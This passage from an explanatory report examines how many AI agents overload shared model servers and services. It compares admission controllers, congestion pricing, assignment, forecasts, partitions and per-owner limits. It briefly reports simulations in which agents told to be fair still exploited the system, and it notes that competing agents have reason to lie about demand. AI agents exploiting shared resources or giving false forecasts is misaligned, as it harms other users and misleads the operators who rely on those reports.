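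To find the cause, the researchers created a surge of short tasks. In one run, they ended all the tasks when the surge stopped, and service recovered within two minutes. In a matching run, they let the tasks finish by themselves, and the number of active tasks was still growing more than an hour later. This overload occurred even though the replayed agents never retried or sent extra requests. They only stayed active longer, because each call took longer.

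The paper describes the process with one equation. If N tasks are active, λ new ones arrive per minute, each needs K model calls, and the server completes X(N) calls per minute, then

dN/dt = λ − X(N)/K.

The last term is the rate at which tasks finish. It rises with N at first, because more agents keep the server busy, then falls as the cache starts to fail. The same arrival rate can therefore match the finishing rate at two values of N. After a surge, the number of tasks returns to normal if N is still below the higher value. Above that value, tasks arrive faster than they finish and the number keeps growing.

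Once congested, a shared system recovers only when load falls far below what it could handle before. In a simulation of a larger system, the server handled 6 new tasks a minute until arrivals surged to four times that rate. After the surge, it stayed congested when arrivals fell to 2.4 a minute and recovered only when they fell to 1.2. A bigger cache let the system recover at a higher load, but it could still get stuck unless some other resource ran short before the cache did.

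#### Limiting the number of active agents

*CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies the internet's rule of additive increase and multiplicative decrease to the number of active agents. Its controller admits two more agents at a time while less than 20% of the cache is in use. It halves the number of active agents when more than 50% of the cache is in use and the server finds less than 20% of the text it looks for there. Otherwise it leaves the number unchanged. Agents above the limit pause between steps and keep their progress.

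They timed a batch of 256 tasks on Qwen3-32B, an open model:

| | 8 processors | 4 processors | 2 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,480 seconds | 2,213 seconds | 2,527 seconds |
| Fixed limit on requests | 2,049 seconds | 1,089 seconds | 1,383 seconds |
| Adaptive limit on agents | 362 seconds | 757 seconds | 846 seconds |

With eight processors, limiting how many agents ran at once made the batch finish four times as fast. The tasks and machines stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that too many agents reduce throughput. Limiting requests instead was less effective because it can delay an agent's next step until the cache has discarded that agent's results.

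Chen and colleagues call fixed limits brittle, but their own controller is also sensitive to its settings. The eight-processor batch took 1,898 seconds when they raised the 50% threshold to 80%, and 2,894 seconds when they instead lowered the 20% threshold for cache use to 10%. Both runs were slower than with no limit.

Lu and colleagues' controller, BASIN, predicts how much cache each task will need at its peak and admits a task only if the total fits. On real hardware, a simplified version delivered up to 1.7 times the useful throughput of the strongest existing scheduler in the test. The researchers tested the full version only in simulation, where it withstood surges of three to six times the normal load, completing at least 95% of tasks and refusing at most 2.2%. *MARS* (2026) also accounts for memory when admitting tasks, for machines that have little of it.

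Pausing an agent in a batch harms nobody, because one owner wants the whole batch done, but pausing an agent on a public server keeps a user waiting. BASIN favours small tasks. With its standard settings, it puts a task that needs 90,000 tokens of cache behind any 30,000-token task that arrives up to 33 minutes later.

In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured which agents bear such delays. Their score compares the service each agent could have claimed under equal sharing with the work it got done, so 1 is a fair share and higher is worse. Protecting active agents' cached results improved the median score from 1.4 to 1.0, but the 99th-percentile score worsened from 6.6 to 10.7. In another test, limiting the number of active agents reduced interference on the processors, and the most delayed agents spent most of their time waiting to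 be admitted.

The Duru scheduler serves the agents furthest behind first and admits a badly delayed agent even when the memory budget is full. It cut the delay of the worst-off agents by an average of 44%, while throughput ranged from 92% to 127% of the best existing system's. Duru doesn't need to predict how long a task will run, so it is easier to trust with unfamiliar agents than a scheduler that does.

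### Charging for congestion

A price can reduce demand without a controller choosing whom to refuse. Suppose 3,000 drivers choose between two roads. The short road takes 10 + n/100 minutes when n cars use it, and the long road always takes 30.

When drivers choose for themselves, 2,000 take the short road. It then takes 30 minutes, the same as the long road, so nobody gains by switching. The best split puts only 1,000 drivers on the short road. They arrive in 20 minutes, the others still need 30, and the average falls to 26.7. Nobody is worse off, but the split won't last, because each driver on the long road could save almost ten minutes by switching.

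The right toll equals the cost of the delay one more driver causes others. At the best split, an extra car on the short road adds a hundredth of a minute to each of 1,000 journeys, or 10 minutes in total. If everyone values a minute at 30 cents, the toll is $3. The short road then takes 20 minutes and costs $3, which is equivalent to 30 minutes, so drivers have no reason to switch roads.

But the toll alone doesn't make any driver better off. Drivers on the short road pay exactly what their saved time is worth, so the whole benefit is the $3,000 that the toll raises. Whether the charge helps the drivers or only the road's owner depends on who receives that money.

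#### Unequal budgets and free tiers

Suppose 1,000 drivers value a minute at $1 and the other 2,000 at 10 cents. The $3 toll still produces the best split, but the same 1,000 people get the short road every day. This is the intended result if their business is urgent, but if they merely have more money, their trivial journeys go ahead of other people's urgent ones. A price on requests would treat agents the same way, since it measures what an owner will pay rather than how much the request matters.

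Sharing the revenue equally would give each driver $1. Drivers on the long road would then have the same 30-minute journey as before the toll and be $1 better off. A service could similarly give every user the same allowance of credits and let agents spend more of them at busy times.

The charge fails if the people choosing the road don't have to pay it. If 2,000 of the 3,000 drivers travel free, they fill the short road until it takes 30 minutes again, and paying drivers have no reason to use it. An agent on a free plan or a flat monthly fee is like the drivers who travel free, unless its developer makes it take the service's costs into account. Free plans therefore need a limit on usage as well.

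Model providers already sell different speeds. Lee and colleagues' survey describes priority tiers, which give faster responses, and flex and batch tiers, which give a discount to customers who can tolerate delay. These tiers can keep flexible work from slowing other work, but if the discount is the same all day, it can't respond to a sudden surge as a toll could.

### Giving agents different places

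A toll only makes agents indifferent between two roads, while assignment determines which one each agent takes. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment with nine jobs and room for eight, even the best independent choices often left capacity unused. The operator can avoid this with a lottery without replacement, shuffling the nine agents and sending the first seven to the larger server and the last two to the smaller one. This completes eight jobs every time.

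Ezaki and colleagues suggest that a coordinating AI could assign jobs one at a time, updating the remaining capacity after each. They haven't tested this, and they propose comparing it with a simple scheduler that has the same information. For two servers with known capacities, the simple scheduler should be hard to beat. An AI might be worth its cost where jobs have requirements that are hard to write down, such as a traveller's preferences.

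Reservations spread agents over time. If 1,000 agents want to use the booking service at ten o'clock, it can give each a random slot within the next ten seconds. The average wait is five seconds, the same as in a queue of 1,000, but no agent has a reason to retry or arrive early. Batch auctions similarly remove the reward for speed. However, if a tenth of the agents book elsewhere before their slots, a tenth of the slots go unused unless the service overbooks.

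Planning for every agent takes information and computing power. The central planner for robots clearly outperformed the local rules but needed far more computing. A planner can also become the bottleneck, as Cursor's integrator did. Central planning is therefore worthwhile when the resource is worth much more than the calculation, such as an hour on a large group of processors. A local rule is good enough for a search that takes milliseconds.

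### Forecasts that everyone can read

If no one can assign places, agents could still tell each other what they intend to do. Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) propose in *Ripple Effect Protocol* that agents also share how their decisions would change if conditions changed. For example, an agent that orders 120 units from a supplier might add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by a tenth. Neighbouring agents combine these statements into shared figures, such as a target stock level, which they use in the next round.

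In a simulated supply chain, customer demand doubled in the fourth round. Agents that shared only their orders and reasons kept ordering too much and then too little. Their total cost was $7,300, and their orders took more than ten rounds to settle. With the protocol, the total cost was $4,251, and orders settled within three or four rounds.

This is useful evidence about overreaction but weaker evidence about congestion. In another test, agents had to agree on a time and price for a film, so they succeeded by making the same choice, whereas a crowded service needs agents to make different choices. Only one test, a fishery with 12 companies, involved a limited shared resource. The protocol kept the fish stock above the viability threshold two seasons longer, but the stock still declined. All the agents ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, and the design assumes they cooperate.

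*Levels of Agentic Coordination* (Chopra, 2025) applies the protocol to a hypothetical rush for concert tickets. An agent learns that other groups are moving from Friday to Tuesday and suggests Tuesday before the Friday rush becomes obvious. But if every agent receives the same hint, the rush may move to Tuesday. Suppose each night has 500 tickets, and 700 of 1,000 agents plan to go on Friday and the other 300 on Tuesday. If all 700 switch in response to the forecast, 1,000 agents will want the 500 Tuesday tickets.

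A useful forecast would have to tell agents what share of them should move. If each of the 700 switched with probability 2/7, about 500 would want each night. Statements about how agents would respond could help calculate that share, but the agents would still need private random numbers to act on it. The experiments with two servers showed that some models use such numbers badly. Competing agents also have a reason to lie, because an agent that wants a Friday ticket gains by announcing a huge Friday crowd.

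### Keeping users apart

A partition reserves capacity for requests that should get through however crowded the service is. Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs on many machines, gives each priority level its own limit on simultaneous requests, as described in its documentation, *API Priority and Fairness*. A flood of requests at one level therefore can't use up another's capacity, and fair queueing keeps senders within a level from crowding each other out. The design proposal, *KEP-1040*, ranks protection from overload first, fairness second and throughput third.

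Partitions make a service slower under normal load. The formula in the first section gives a mean delay of 50 milliseconds for a service that can complete 100 requests a second and receives 80. If the service is split into ten equal partitions, each with a tenth of the capacity and a tenth of the demand, the mean delay rises to 500 milliseconds, because a busy partition can't use the spare capacity of an idle one.

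A single reserve for urgent requests is less wasteful. Suppose the service reserves capacity for 20 urgent requests a second and only five arrive. Their mean delay is 67 milliseconds, even if ordinary demand doubles. Ordinary requests, with 75 arriving each second and capacity for 80, have a mean delay of 200 milliseconds. Letting them use idle parts of the reserve would reduce this delay, provided the service can take the capacity back quickly.

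Kubernetes (2020) also uses shuffle sharding, which assigns each sender a combination of queues. Suppose 1,001 senders share 20 queues and one sender floods the service. If each sender has a single queue, the flood blocks about 50 others. If each has a random set of four and every request joins the shortest queue in its sender's set, the flood completely blocks another sender only when all four of their queues match. There are 4,845 possible sets, so the flood probably blocks nobody completely.

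#### Limits per owner

Limiting each agent separately gives owners a reason to start more agents. If one owner runs one agent and another runs nine, dividing capacity equally among agents gives the second owner 90% of it, while dividing it equally among owners gives each owner half.

Lee and colleagues apply this idea to tasks. If G processors serve N tasks and a task has k agents at work, each of its agents gets

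min(1, G/(Nk))

of a processor. With four processors and eight tasks, a lone agent gets half a processor, and five agents on one task get a tenth each. Starting helpers gains the task nothing while processors are scarce. The owner could still start eight separate tasks, however, so a public service needs the outer limit to apply to the owner.

*Queuing and Scheduling*, from the same textbook as the chapter on token buckets, recommends hierarchical queueing for dividing capacity among customers and among the groups within each customer. Anthropic sets limits for a whole organisation, which can then cap its own teams. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute caps one team at 30,000, so the others always have at least 10,000.

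### Knowing who owns an agent

A limit per owner works only if the service can tell owners apart. This is easy inside one company, where Kubernetes can treat a user name or a group as the owner. It is harder on the open web, where one person can open a hundred accounts. Anthropic starts new customers on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud, and this makes a new account less valuable. Even a strict cap such as arXiv's two papers a month depends on each submitter having only one identity.

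Technical standards solve part of this. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets a program sign a web request so that the service can check which key signed it. An AI company's signature can show that a request came from its product, but not how many of that product's agents belong to the same person. Standards also cover only part of how services signal their limits. The code for "too many requests" and the header that gives the wait time are standard, but Anthropic's more detailed headers use the company's own names, so a developer has to handle such headers separately for each provider.

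Stronger identity checks reduce privacy. A service that knows whom every agent works for can connect a person's searches for doctors, lawyers and jobs, even if the agent never buys anything. Enforcing a limit on searches would not justify requiring a passport or a phone number.

The company that runs the agent could instead vouch for its users by giving each one a separate, permanent code for each website. A booking service could then limit each user without learning a name, and two services couldn't use the codes to match their records. The company would still know who was behind every code, and websites would have to trust it not to issue extra ones. This system could also shut out people who run their own agents unless services accept some other proof. A small anonymous allowance may be enough for requests that use few resources. Proof of identity makes more sense for scarce tickets or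 medical appointments, where each fake user can take a real person's place.

### A warning from the obstacle before an exit

One control studied in crowd research is placing a column in front of a door. In simulations, Helbing and colleagues found that a column slightly to one side could relieve the pressure and improve the flow. Later experiments with grains and sheep also found benefits. In the trials with Spanish soldiers, an obstacle reduced dangerous sideways surges but didn't clearly speed up the exit. A venue that installed one to empty a room faster could therefore lose floor space without emptying the room any faster.

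Controls for agents carry the same risk, because many of the encouraging results come from simulations or replayed tasks. Replayed agents can't respond to a new rule by splitting their tasks, resending requests or opening more accounts. An operator should first try a new limit on a small part of the traffic and measure useful throughput and the longest waits, because the average can improve while some users get nothing.

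### Who can impose each control

| Control | Failures it helps prevent | Main weakness | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token buckets | Saturation by a few heavy senders | Many small senders can still surge together | The service |
| Fair queueing | Weaker users shut out | Doesn't add capacity | The service |
| Load shedding, newest first | Throughput decline, self-sustaining overload | Some requests never get an answer | The service |
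| Limits on active agents | Throughput decline and self-sustaining overload on model servers | Agents wait outside instead | The model provider, or the owner of a batch |
| Congestion charges | Saturation, concentration | Unequal budgets, free plans | The service, or a public authority |
| Assignment | Concentration, deadlock | Covers only agents that take part | Whoever runs all the agents or all the servers |
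| Shared forecasts | Overreaction to changes in demand | Can align choices | Agent developers acting together |
| Partitions | Lost urgent messages, spreading outages | Idle capacity | The service |

To prevent deadlock, the planner has to assign everything an agent needs in one step.

The owner of a bottleneck can apply most of these controls alone and usually has a good reason to. Balancing load across rival services is harder. If agents all crowd onto one booking site, its owner can refuse them but has little reason to send them to a competitor, and the competitor can't see the queue. The AI companies are better placed to do this, because two of them send most of the agent requests in the traffic data from the first section. They could spread their own agents across equally good sites without any agreement between the sites, though this would also give them a great deal of power over which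 sites get customers.

Asking agents to behave well is a poor substitute for any of these controls. Huang and colleagues found in simulations that warnings and instructions to be fair often failed when agents still benefited from exploiting the system and nothing in the environment stopped them.
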